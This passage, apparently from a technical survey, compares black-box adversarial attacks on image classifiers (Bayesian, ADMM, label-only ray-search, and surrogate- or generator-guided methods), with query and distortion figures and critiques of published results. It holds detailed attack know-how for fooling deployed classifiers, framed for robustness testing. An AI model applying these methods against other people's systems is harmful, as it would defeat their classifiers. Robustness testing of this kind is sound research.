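BO-ADMM's kernel has a separate length scale for each pixel value. Including θ₀ and the noise variance, the attack has to fit 786 parameters on MNIST and 3,074 on CIFAR-10 to about 50 loss values. The slope of the predicted loss μ depends only on the directions from the current perturbation to the queried ones, so 50 queries can describe the slope in at most 50 directions, which cover little of the space.

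Poor length scales can make the queries useless. Two random points in a 784-dimensional unit cube are typically about 11.4 apart. If every length scale is 1, the kernel between them is about two billionths, so a query at one point gives almost no information about the other. Slightly longer length scales barely change this, so a gradient-based fitting program has almost no gradient to follow. If every length scale is √784 = 28, the kernel is 0.88 and each query informs predictions across the cube.

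Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, made standard Bayesian optimisation work much better by making the expected length scales grow with the dimension. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, traced many failures to vanishing gradients during fitting, and found that methods that search locally suit high-dimensional problems better. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, got consistently strong results with Matérn kernels, while the popular squared-exponential kernel often did poorly. BO-ADMM uses a Matérn kernel, but Zhao and colleagues don't give its starting length scales.

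*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found that a simple model with a modified linear kernel, which amounts to fitting a linear function, rivals the most sophisticated methods.

A full-size ImageNet search is still hard. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes Bayesian optimisation over all 268,203 numbers as practically infeasible, and Zhao and colleagues report no ImageNet results for BO-ADMM.

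### Fewer queries, larger perturbations

Zhao and colleagues ran 1,800 targeted attacks with each method on each dataset.

| | MNIST, BO-ADMM | MNIST, ZO-ADMM | CIFAR-10, BO-ADMM | CIFAR-10, ZO-ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 87% | 98.3% | 84.1% | 98.7% |
| Queries to first success | 52.1 | 493.6 | 46.3 | 421 |
| ℓ2 size | 7.7 | 1.975 | 5.29 | 0.417 |
| Largest change | 0.71 | 0.513 | 0.62 | 0.039 |

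BO-ADMM used about a ninth of the queries, but its perturbations were four times as large on MNIST and nearly thirteen times as large on CIFAR-10. It also failed more often, even though larger perturbations should make success easier.

A first success means little unless the perturbation is small, because an attacker who has a picture of the target class can succeed with one query by submitting that picture. BO-ADMM alone is therefore a poor way to measure how close an image is to being misclassified.

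Zhao and colleagues say the perturbations are large because BO-ADMM controls them imprecisely. The zero mean may be part of the reason, since it makes distant perturbations look promising.

### Switching to gradient estimates

BO-ZO-ADMM uses Bayesian optimisation in the early ADMM rounds to find a successful perturbation, then switches to ZO-ADMM's gradient estimates to reduce the distortion. Zhao and colleagues report in an appendix that it reached the same ℓ2 distortion as ZO-ADMM with 23% fewer queries on MNIST (380 rather than 493) and 24% fewer on CIFAR-10 (320 rather than 421).

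This comparison is hard to interpret because 493 and 421 are the numbers of queries ZO-ADMM used to reach its first successful attack, and its distortion keeps falling after that. If ZO-ADMM needed more queries to reach its reported distortion, the hybrid saved more queries than we would calculate from these figures.

The CIFAR-10 result is also hard to reconcile with the published weights. With those weights, the perturbation shrinks by at most about 1% per round once the attack succeeds and the loss is flat. Going from BO-ADMM's 5.29 to ZO-ADMM's 0.417 would therefore take about 255 rounds, or 5,400 queries. The hybrid probably used different weights, or switched before the perturbation grew that large. On MNIST, each round can remove a sixth of the perturbation, so going from 7.7 to 1.975 could take only eight rounds, or 168 queries.

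The appendix omits the success rate, the number of images, the switching rule, the number of queries each stage used, and how the second stage sets z and u. Without these details, a tester can't reproduce the hybrid or tell how often it would fail.

A simple rule is to switch at the first success, or after about 50 queries if none has come. A more flexible rule is to note how much the last 21 Bayesian queries lowered the objective, try one round of gradient estimates, and keep whichever method lowered it more. Neither rule has published results for this attack. Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, point to two general-purpose optimisers, BLOSSOM and TREGO, that also switch between global and local search, and warn that such combinations need careful budgeting.

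When switching from Bayesian optimisation to gradient estimates, the safest start is to set both copies of the perturbation, δ and z, to the best successful perturbation and reset u to 0. Suppose an MNIST pixel has δ = 0.7, z = 0.2 and u = −5 after the Bayesian stage. If the tester keeps that u, the next z-update gives a = 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 and raises z to 1.0. With u = 0, z would rise only to 0.58.

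The second stage may find only the smallest perturbation near the one it started from. A tester who wants the distance to the nearest failure should also run ZO-ADMM from the original image and keep the smaller perturbation.

### Later Bayesian attacks

Bayesian attacks can work with small perturbations if the perturbation size is strictly limited. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) allowed each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by at most 8/255, or 0.031, which keeps the perturbation's ℓ2 size below 1.74. In targeted attacks on three networks, ordinary Bayesian optimisation succeeded 74% to 83% of the time and averaged 223 to 244 queries per successful attack. BO-ADMM had a similar success rate with perturbations at least three times as large, though on a different network.

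The same researchers then replaced the zero mean with the loss f′ of a surrogate model. Their method, P-BO, predicts

μ = cᵀK⁻¹(y − λy′) + λf′,

where y′ lists the surrogate's losses at the queried points and λ sets how much to trust it. The process now has to learn only the difference between the two models. The known penalty in BO-ADMM could enter in the same way, always with a weight of 1 because it is exact.

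In untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks, P-BO needed 14 to 19 queries on average, compared with 81 to 93 with a zero mean. Its median was 11 queries, and the first ten were random, so at least half of the successful attacks needed no more than one guided query. Much of the gain therefore probably came from examples that transferred directly from the surrogate.

A poor surrogate can make the attack worse. Against Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the success rate fell from 89.2% with a zero mean to 60.8% with λ fixed at 1. When the attack fitted λ to the queries, the success rate rose to 91.4% and the average number of queries fell from 169 to 115.

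Attackers can also search for a smaller perturbation and enlarge it to the size of the image, as *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) did using only labels. In Cheng and colleagues' Inception-v3 test, this raised the success rate of ordinary Bayesian optimisation from 89.2% to 94.1% and cut the average number of queries to 104. Adding the fitted surrogate reduced that average to 81. But if each number in the small perturbation controls a block of pixels, the attack cannot change one pixel alone, so the method suits ℓ2 or ℓ∞ better than ℓ0.

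Another option is to search the inputs of an image generator. In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) found that such a Bayesian attack succeeded on all 20 pairs of MNIST classes after an average of 36 queries. But the attack produces new images instead of small changes to an existing one, so the query count doesn't measure how much an existing image must change before the classifier fails.

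Suwandi and Yin infer the gradient from the Gaussian process itself. Their method, GRAPE, chooses five queries to reduce uncertainty about the gradient at the current point. It then takes up to 30 steps, each in the direction in which the loss, if it falls, is expected to fall most, and adds every new answer to the Gaussian process.

| Untargeted attack | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|
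| Random search | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| With length scales adapted to the dimension | 1,381 | 2,114 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

Some of GRAPE's advantage may come from its longer steps. Its step size was a tenth of the search region's diameter, ten times that of MPD, the gradient-based method it builds on. MPD needed 827 queries on MNIST.

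Studies also disagree sharply on how many queries ordinary Bayesian optimisation needs. On CIFAR-10, it took 2,563 queries in Suwandi and Yin's test, about 30 times as many as in Cheng and colleagues', despite a looser limit (0.2 instead of 0.031). Cheng and colleagues started with length scales of √d and used a different rule for choosing queries. Length scales alone are unlikely to explain the gap, since adapting them reduced Suwandi and Yin's query count by only 18%. A tester should therefore check an implementation on a few images before relying on published counts.

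P-BO and GRAPE both stop at the first successful perturbation within a fixed size limit, and neither minimises a distortion term. Either could replace the first stage of BO-ZO-ADMM, with the limit set low to keep the starting perturbation small, but neither study tested this.

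## When the model returns only a label

The attacks described so far read probabilities from the model. If it returns only a label, Zhao and colleagues replace the queried loss with

f = max over j ≠ t of H_j − H_t,

where H_j is 1 if the model answers with class j and 0 otherwise. This loss is −1 if the model returns the target class t and 1 if it returns any other class.

### Averaging a loss with two values

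A gradient estimate needs a loss that changes when the image changes slightly. The label-only loss changes only at the decision boundary, where the label switches. Near the original image, all 21 queries for an estimate give a loss of 1, so the estimated gradient is 0. A perturbation that has gone 99% of the way to the target class also has a loss of 1, the same as no perturbation.

Even if a probe crosses the boundary, the size of the estimate contains no information about the model. With the MNIST settings, one crossing among 20 probes gives an estimate of length 784/(0.5 × 20) × 2, or about 157, for any classifier.

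Zhao and colleagues smooth the loss by averaging it over N random shifts of the image:

f_μ = (1/N) Σ f(x0 + δ + μu_i, t).

Each u_i is a random point in a ball of radius 1, and μ sets the size of the shifts. If seven of N = 10 shifted images get the target label, the average is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4. If a small change to δ raises that number to eight, the average falls to −0.6, so the attacker can detect the improvement.

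Each loss value now requires N queries. With N = 10 and Q = 20, one ADMM iteration takes 10 × 21 = 210 queries, ten times as many as when the model returns probabilities.

The averaging helps only very close to the boundary, because a random shift in thousands of dimensions runs almost parallel to it. On MNIST, where μ is 1, a typical shift moves the image only 0.036 towards or away from a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10, where μ is 0.1, a typical shift moves the image 0.002, while a typical gradient probe moves it 0.009. If the boundary is roughly flat at that scale, nearly all ten shifts return the same label for most CIFAR-10 probes. A tester could probably learn more by using those queries to try new directions.

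### Starting from the target class

The label-only attack starts from an image that the model already assigns to the target class, because the loss is flat around the original image x0. The first δ is the difference between that starting image and x0. The z-update then shrinks the perturbation until some of the shifted images lose the target label, and the gradient estimate moves the perturbation back toward the target class.

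When an attack starts from an input that already gets a label the attacker wants, it has succeeded from the outset, so the number of queries to first success is uninformative. A tester should report either the number of queries needed to reach a stated distortion or the distortion that remains after a stated number of queries. Zhao and colleagues report the first measure, but they keep the heading "query count on initial success" in their table and explain the change in a footnote.

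They compared ZO-ADMM with the boundary attack, an earlier label-only method. The boundary attack also starts from a misclassified image, then takes a random walk along the decision boundary towards the original.

| Dataset and attack | Success | ℓ2 size | Queries to that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, boundary attack | 99% | 2.21 | 25,328 |
| MNIST, ZO-ADMM | 100% | 2.17 | 7,603 |
| CIFAR-10, boundary attack | 100% | 0.421 | 16,720 |
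| CIFAR-10, ZO-ADMM | 100% | 0.415 | 6,213 |

ZO-ADMM used 70% fewer queries on MNIST and 63% fewer on CIFAR-10. (The paper's table gives 62% for MNIST, which doesn't match its own counts.) The final distortions are close to those of the score-based version, so hiding the probabilities mainly increased the number of queries the attack needed.

As with BO-ZO-ADMM, the CIFAR-10 query count is hard to reconcile with the published weights, which shrink the perturbation too slowly. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are typically more than 10 apart in ℓ2 distance, and shrinking the perturbation from 10 to 0.415 with those weights would take about 320 iterations, or 67,000 queries. The label-only runs probably used other weights or first moved the starting image closer to the boundary. Zhao and colleagues also describe their example images as close to the originals after about 20,000 queries, well above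 either average query count.

### Searching over directions

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, avoid the two-valued loss altogether. Their attack, OPT, searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. For a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model misclassifies x0 + λθ/‖θ‖₂.

For a targeted attack, the model must return class t instead. Unlike ADMM, this method nests one problem inside the other. The outer problem is to minimise g(θ) over all directions, and the inner problem is to find the distance g(θ) for one direction.

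The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but the distance to the boundary, g, usually changes gradually with direction. The attacker can therefore apply a random gradient estimate to g.

In this formulation, the attacker has to query the model to find the distortion, which is the smallest perturbation size that works in a given direction. There is no weight γ to choose, and every measured distance comes with a working adversarial example. But the attacker loses the closed-form distortion step and some flexibility. For instance, moving along a fixed direction never changes how many pixels differ from the original, so the distance search can't reduce ℓ0.

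Suppose the boundary distance was 2 in the last direction and is 2.034 in a slightly different direction, which the attacker now wants to measure. Starting from 2, OPT raises the distance by 1% at a time until the label changes. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last two distances tried, here until the interval is narrower than 0.001.

| Query | Distance tested | Label | Boundary lies between |
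|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0000 | original | 2.0000 and above |
| 2 | 2.0200 | original | 2.0200 and above |
| 3 | 2.0402 | wrong | 2.0200 and 2.0402 |
| 4 | 2.0201 | original | 2.0201 and 2.0402 |
| 5 | 2.0302 | original | 2.0302 and 2.0402 |
| 6 | 2.0352 | wrong | 2.0302 and 2.0352 |
| 7 | 2.0327 | original | 2.0327 and 2.0352 |
| 8 | 2.0339 | original | 2.0339 and 2.0352 |
| 9 | 2.0345 | wrong | 2.0339 and 2.0345 |

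The search returns 2.0345, the endpoint that fools the model. Query 4 nearly repeats query 2 because the published algorithm halves the interval from 2.0000, not from 2.0200. Fixing this would save one query.

Measuring one distance takes nine queries here, so a gradient estimate from OPT's 20 random directions would take about 180, not counting any used to choose the step size. The tolerance may also need to be tighter. OPT divides differences in distance by 0.005, so an error of 0.001 in a difference becomes an error of 0.2 in the slope.

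In untargeted attacks on 100 MNIST images, OPT reached an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.05 after 51,683 queries, while the boundary attack reached 1.12 after 60,293. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the better attack depended on the number of queries, so a comparison at a single distortion or query count can favour either. At around 60,000 queries, the two had similar distortions, 0.276 for OPT and 0.285 for the boundary attack. At around 141,000, the boundary attack's was smaller, at 0.221 against 0.237.

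### Using one query per direction

In the example, the first query already showed that the new direction was worse, because the model still gave the original label at the old distance. The other eight queries only measured how much worse. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) skips those eight. It tests each random direction once at the current distance and records +1 if the boundary is farther away or −1 if it is closer. Adding up the directions, each multiplied by its sign, gives a rough estimate of the gradient. Sign-OPT uses 200 directions per estimate, which takes about as many queries as OPT needs for 20.

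These are the average ℓ2 sizes in untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset.

| Attack | MNIST, 4,000 queries | MNIST, 14,000 | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | CIFAR-10, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 4.24 | 2.13 | 3.12 | 0.78 |
| OPT | 3.65 | 1.76 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Sign-OPT | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The white-box baseline in the Sign-OPT test was probably poorly tuned. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack averaged a distortion of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 in that test, compared with 0.13 for Sign-OPT. In the OPT paper, the same attack averaged 0.10 on the same type of network, after a search for the best weight on each image.

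Zhao and colleagues did not test ZO-ADMM against OPT or Sign-OPT. In targeted attacks on MNIST, Sign-OPT needed about 12,000 queries to reach a distortion of 1.51, while ZO-ADMM needed 7,603 to reach 2.17. These figures were measured on different images and at different distortions, so they don't show which attack is more efficient.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

If the limit is on the largest change to any number, the attacker can search only directions made of +1 and −1, which change every number by the same amount. An attack called RayS does this. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how RayS flips the signs in one block of the image at a time and keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer. It then moves on to smaller blocks. But it still uses a binary search to measure the distance to the boundary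 in each promising direction.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compares two directions without finding the exact distance at which either starts to fool the model. The attacker makes each direction by flipping a different block of the current one, then tests both at the current distance r. If neither fools the model, the attacker keeps the current direction. If only one does, the attacker switches to it. If both do, the attacker tries other distances until only one succeeds.

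Suppose both directions work at r = 0.4 and neither works at 0.2. The attacker tries 0.3, where only one works, so that direction becomes the new best and r becomes 0.3. This takes six queries. (The printed pseudocode updates the search range in the wrong order and would try 0.1 instead of 0.3, so a tester should follow the written description.)

A variant, ADBA-md, uses a distribution fitted to earlier measurements to choose each test distance so that a direction is equally likely to succeed or fail there. If the results for the two directions are independent, they differ half the time. A comparison then takes two attempts on average, or four queries, whereas RayS needs about ten queries to measure one distance to within 0.001. In the experiments, ADBA-md averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per iteration. This average is weaker evidence for the four-query estimate than it seems, because it includes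 iterations that ended after two queries when neither direction worked.

Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on six undefended ImageNet models, with 1,000 images per model, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Attack | ResNet-50: success | Mean queries | ViT-B32: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 2,097 | 16.2% | 3,292 |
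| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 30.8% | 3,499 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 98.8% | 1,005 |
| ADBA | 99.1% | 794 | 98.9% | 694 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 686 | 99.7% | 629 |

The comparison with RayS is the most informative because both attacks search the same kind of directions. OPT and Sign-OPT instead start from random directions whose entries vary in size. In an image this large, the biggest entry is more than four times the typical one, so most pixels use less than a quarter of the permitted change.

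ADBA changes every input value and stops as soon as r falls to ε, so it suits testing a model at a fixed ℓ∞ limit, not finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation. Liu and colleagues add that it always starts from the same direction, which brightens every pixel, and that it has no convergence guarantee.

A targeted version would also lack a starting direction that is known to work without a search. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) took images from the target class and kept only the sign of each difference from the original. The resulting direction reached the target class at some distance in 38.7% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet. Keeping only the signs discards the size of each change, so the path usually misses the target-class image, and the attacker may need many queries to find a direction that works.

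### Better gradients and momentum

For ℓ2 attacks, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) improves on Sign-OPT's rough gradient by adding a direction from a surrogate model. This direction comes from the surrogate's gradient at its own decision boundary along θ, and finding that boundary takes no queries to the target. One version, Prior-Sign-OPT, tests the direction once, like any random one. Prior-OPT combines the random directions into one, then measures how the boundary distance changes along that direction and along the surrogate's. These measurements take extra binary searches but give each direction an appropriate weight.

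Their formulas show why the weight matters. The cosine similarity between an estimated and a true gradient is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On a CIFAR-10 image with 200 directions, Sign-OPT averages about 0.20. If the surrogate's gradient has a similarity of 0.3, Prior-OPT reaches at least 0.36, but Prior-Sign-OPT reaches only 0.21 because it counts the surrogate's gradient as one of 200 equally weighted directions.

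*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to ray search. ARS-OPT estimates the gradient at a point between the current direction and a running record of earlier movement, then updates both. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients, and ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a 9,408-dimensional space instead of the full image space.

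Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an idealised version shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, if g is smooth and convex. But g depends only on the direction of θ, and a bounded function of this kind is convex only if it is constant, so the proof does not cover a real attack.

The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images against an undefended Inception-v4 network. The table gives the average ℓ2 distortion for each method, and Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT used one surrogate.

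| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 65.2 | 16.3 |
| Prior-OPT | 18.1 | 4.0 | 49.8 | 19.8 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 65.5 | 12.7 |
| PARS-OPT | 14.0 | 3.8 | 49.4 | 13.7 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 59.2 | 7.4 |

The surrogate helped most early on. In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT eventually fell behind Sign-OPT, perhaps because a direction that reaches the target class in one model may not reach it in another. When this happens, Ma and colleagues have to choose a different target class for the surrogate, so the surrogate's gradient can be misleading.

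Momentum alone gave mixed results. It helped in long targeted attacks, but in untargeted attacks ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT at 10,000 queries. On a second network, Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT had a lower distortion than Sign-OPT, 7.2 against 9.9. Searching a smaller space had a larger effect on Inception-v4, cutting ARS-OPT's untargeted distortion from 9.3 to 3.9. QEBA, an older attack that also searches a smaller space, reached 3.7 without this kind of momentum.

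## Adding local models and image generators

In the ADMM attacks, the white-box part consists of the distortion term and the limits on the perturbation. Many attackers also have a surrogate model or an image generator, which they can run and differentiate as often as they like without querying the target. But a surrogate can only estimate how the target will respond, whereas the size of a perturbation can be computed exactly from the formula for D.

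An attacker can start the search from a surrogate's adversarial example, search over mixtures of surrogates, or search the inputs of a network trained to produce perturbations. In each case, the attacker uses queries to the target to correct the local models' mistakes.

### Starting from a surrogate's adversarial example

*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) combines transfer attacks with gradient estimates. For each image, the attacker runs a white-box attack on several surrogates at once, lowering the sum of their losses over 100 steps. The attacker then sends the result to the target, and if it succeeds, the attack ends after that one query. Otherwise, the attacker starts an ordinary query attack from that result, but still measures the perturbation from the original image.

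They tried this with AutoZOOM and with the query-limited attack of Ilyas and colleagues, usually called NES. For AutoZOOM, they dropped the distortion term and clipped every change to a fixed limit ε. All the attacks on undefended models targeted the class the model considered least likely. The table gives the average number of queries per successful example, including queries spent on failed attacks.

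| Dataset and attack | Direct transfers | Success, from original | Success, from surrogate's example | Queries, from original | Queries, from surrogate's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 91.3% | 98.9% | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST, NES | 62.8% | 77.5% | 89.2% | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 63.6% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1,091 | 340 |
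| ImageNet, AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 100% | 100% | 18,797 | 14,430 |

On the two small datasets, more than 60% of the images took a single query. The surrogate's example was also a useful starting point when it did not transfer. On the remaining MNIST images, AutoZOOM's queries per success fell from 3,248 to 770. On ImageNet hardly any examples transferred, so nearly all of the saving there (32% for AutoZOOM and 23% for NES) came from better starting points. The paper's stated limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image cannot be right, because the averages exceed it.

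A tester could start ZO-ADMM in the same way, by setting both copies of the perturbation to the surrogate's perturbation and u to 0.

The query attack also produces labelled images, which the attacker can use to retrain the surrogates. Suya and colleagues kept the images that the attack reached by following its estimated gradient and discarded the random probes. On MNIST, retraining during the AutoZOOM attacks raised the share of examples that transferred from 60.6% to 74.7%, and queries per success fell from 282 to 194. On CIFAR-10, the share that transferred fell from 65.6% to 19.7%, and queries per success rose from 276 to 459. They did not try retraining on ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation.

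They suggest that the images from one attack are too alike to make good training data. Their retraining set also began with only the 1,000 images under attack, which may be enough for handwritten digits but not for photographs. A tester who retrains surrogates should keep the old versions and go back to them if fewer examples transfer.

Suya and colleagues also considered adding the surrogate's gradient to the estimated one, but dropped the idea because the two models' gradients were almost at right angles. A small similarity can still be useful. In d dimensions, a random direction accounts for 1/d of the gradient's squared length on average. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.05 accounts for 0.0025 of it, as much as about 8 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image or about 670 on an image sized for Inception-v3. Prior-OPT later used surrogate gradients successfully in label-only attacks.

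The word "batch" in the title refers to choosing which images to attack first. Among the ImageNet images that did not transfer, the easiest tenth took 1,522 queries each with NES, about a tenth of the overall average. The first query gives the attacker the target's loss on the surrogate's example, which partly predicts how easy the image is. Someone who needs any ten adversarial examples out of 100 images can save over 70% of the queries this way. A tester measuring a model's robustness on a whole test set doesn't get this saving, because they can't skip the hard images.

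### Searching over mixtures of surrogates

BASES, an attack from Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, nests one problem inside another. The attacker gives each of N surrogates a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. The inner problem finds a perturbation that works on this weighted mixture:

δ*(w) = the minimiser of Σ w_i f_i(x0 + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

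Here f_i is the loss on surrogate i, so the attacker can solve the problem by ordinary gradient steps without queries. The outer problem uses the target's answers to adjust the weights:

minimise f(x0 + δ*(w), t) over w.

The attacker starts with equal weights and makes one query. If the attack fails, they pick a surrogate and try two new sets of weights, one that slightly raises that surrogate's weight and one that slightly lowers it. They solve the inner problem for each set, query the target with both perturbations, and keep the set with the lower loss. Then they move on to another surrogate.

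Most of the tests used 20 surrogates, and adjusting each of the 20 weights once takes 40 queries. Measuring the slope along each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 pixel image, with two queries per number, would take 301,056 queries.

Cai and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three ImageNet networks with ε = 16/255, or 0.063, and at most 50 queries. BASES succeeded on 95.9% to 99.7% of images and needed 1.8 to 3.0 queries on average. TREMBA, an attack that searches the inputs of a generator, succeeded on 85% to 91% and needed 70 to 100 queries.

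Good surrogates explain much of this result. With equal weights, the attack on VGG-19 succeeded on 54% of images at the first query, and adjusting the weights raised this to 96% by the fiftieth. The surrogates included models closely related to every target, such as VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19. In a label-only test, Cai and colleagues adjusted the weights against a local VGG-19 and then sent the resulting series of images to six other models. Nearly all the attacks on five of these models succeeded. On the sixth, a large vision transformer, the success rate rose only from 18% to 63%, although the surrogates included a smaller model of the same type.

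BASES also replaces many of the queries with local computation. With 20 surrogates, each perturbation took about 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so a full run of 50 queries would take about 15 minutes per image.

The attacker gives up most of the possible perturbations in exchange for these savings. Suppose the slope of the loss at one pixel is 3 on one surrogate and 1 on another. Every weighted average of the two is positive, so the inner attack always darkens the pixel. If the target fails only when that pixel gets brighter, no choice of weights will work, however many queries the attacker makes.

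In *DifAttack++*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reran BASES with only three surrogates and a tighter limit of ε = 12/255 (0.047). In targeted attacks on four ImageNet networks, BASES succeeded on 12.5% to 35.3% of images within 10,000 queries. NES, which used no surrogates, succeeded on 37.7% to 54.3% under the same limits. Because the three weights in BASES add up to 1, the attacker searches only two dimensions, and thousands of queries can add little if none of those mixtures works.

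A BASES attack may therefore fail more because of the surrogates than because of the target. A tester should search over the pixels, starting from the attack's best perturbation, before concluding that the target is robust.

One way to widen the set of perturbations is to add randomness. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations*, did this for label-only attacks. Their objective has the familiar two parts:

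minimise ‖δ‖ + λ(1 − I),

where I is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The weight λ is so large that any success beats any failure.

In each round, the attacker alters the original image slightly, for example by adding noise, and picks one surrogate at random. They run a white-box attack on that surrogate with a randomly chosen distortion limit and send the result to the target. After a success, the attacker lowers the maximum limit for later rounds and raises the chance of picking that surrogate again. The attack keeps looking for smaller perturbations, whereas BASES stops at the first success. On four commercial image-recognition services, Shen and colleagues report about 90% success with an average of 200 queries.

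### Searching the inputs of a generator

TREMBA comes from Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*. An encoder network compresses the original image into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder network turns z into a perturbation:

δ = ε tanh(decoder(z)).

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no change can exceed ε and the attacker does not have to project the perturbation. Huang and Zhang trained both networks to produce perturbations that fool the surrogates. To attack a new target, they kept the decoder fixed and adjusted z using random gradient estimates. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, z had 1,568 numbers.

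For targeted attacks on ImageNet, Huang and Zhang set ε to 0.031 and chose "tench", a kind of fish, as the target class. TREMBA succeeded on 96% to 99% of images across four networks and averaged 853 to 1,210 queries. NES, searching the pixels directly, had nearly the same success rates but averaged 10,276 to 14,418 queries. Both sets of averages include a penalty for failures.

AutoZOOM also searched a smaller space in this test, but its decoder had learned only to reproduce images. It succeeded on at most 32% of images, so training on the surrogates mattered more than shrinking the search space. The TREMBA perturbations contained patterns resembling fish scales, which would help explain why they worked on several networks.

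The main drawback is that each target class needs its own generator, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would mean training 1,000 generators.

DifAttack++ avoids this by learning to separate how an image looks from how classifiers label it. One network splits each clean image into two arrays of numbers, a "visual feature" and an "adversarial feature", and a second network does the same for adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues trained the networks by swapping features between a clean image and an adversarial version made using the surrogates. If a decoder combines the clean image's visual feature with the adversarial version's adversarial feature, the result should look like the clean image but fool the surrogates. The opposite combination should look like the adversarial version but get the correct label.

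During an attack, the visual feature of the original image stays fixed. The attacker draws random perturbations at a quarter of the image's width and height, enlarges them, and adds them to the image. They extract the adversarial feature from each result, combine it with the fixed visual feature, and decode the pair into a picture. They then clip the picture to the limit ε and query the target. As in NES, the attacker uses the answers to update the average of the random perturbations. For a 224 × 224 image, the attacker searches over 9,408 numbers and changes the adversarial feature only indirectly.

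The search can start from the original image or from a surrogate's adversarial example. The table shows targeted attacks with ε = 12/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages appear to count each failure as 10,000 queries. MCGSquare is a strong attack that also uses surrogates.

| Attack | ResNet-101: success | Mean queries | ConvNeXt-Base: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 10.6% | 9,606 | 11.1% | 9,471 |
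| DifAttack++, from original | 69.0% | 6,419 | 100% | 1,706 |
| MCGSquare | 75.5% | 6,079 | 100% | 2,762 |
| DifAttack++, from surrogate's example | 94.0% | 1,460 | 100% | 705 |

NES and DifAttack++ update the perturbation by the same method, so the gap between them comes mainly from the spaces they search. NES searched at full resolution, while DifAttack++ searched a smaller space of learned features, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the learned features from the effect of the smaller space.

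The surrogate's example reduced the average number of queries by 77% on ResNet-101 and 59% on ConvNeXt-Base. Without a surrogate's starting point, using separate networks for clean and adversarial images cut the average on ConvNeXt-Base from 3,850 queries to 1,669. Liu and colleagues also added layers to separate the two features more thoroughly, but the average for targeted attacks rose slightly, to 1,706.

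DifAttack++ can also attack a model whose classes differ from those of the surrogates, because it does not need the surrogates after training. After training on ImageNet, it succeeded in 90% of targeted attacks on a CLIP model that classified photographs of food, compared with 29.5% for NES. It succeeded less often (57.5%) on ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed from unusual angles.

TREMBA and DifAttack++ both treat the known distortion as a hard limit, ε. They stop at the first success within that limit and do not look for a smaller perturbation. Fixing the visual feature in DifAttack++ makes a conspicuous change less likely, but it does not measure the change.

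### Treating loss and distortion as probabilities

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, describe adversarial examples as samples from a product of two probability distributions:

p_adv(x) ∝ p_victim(x) × p_distance(x).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The victim distribution gives high probability to images that the target model misclassifies, and the distance distribution gives high probability to images close to the original:

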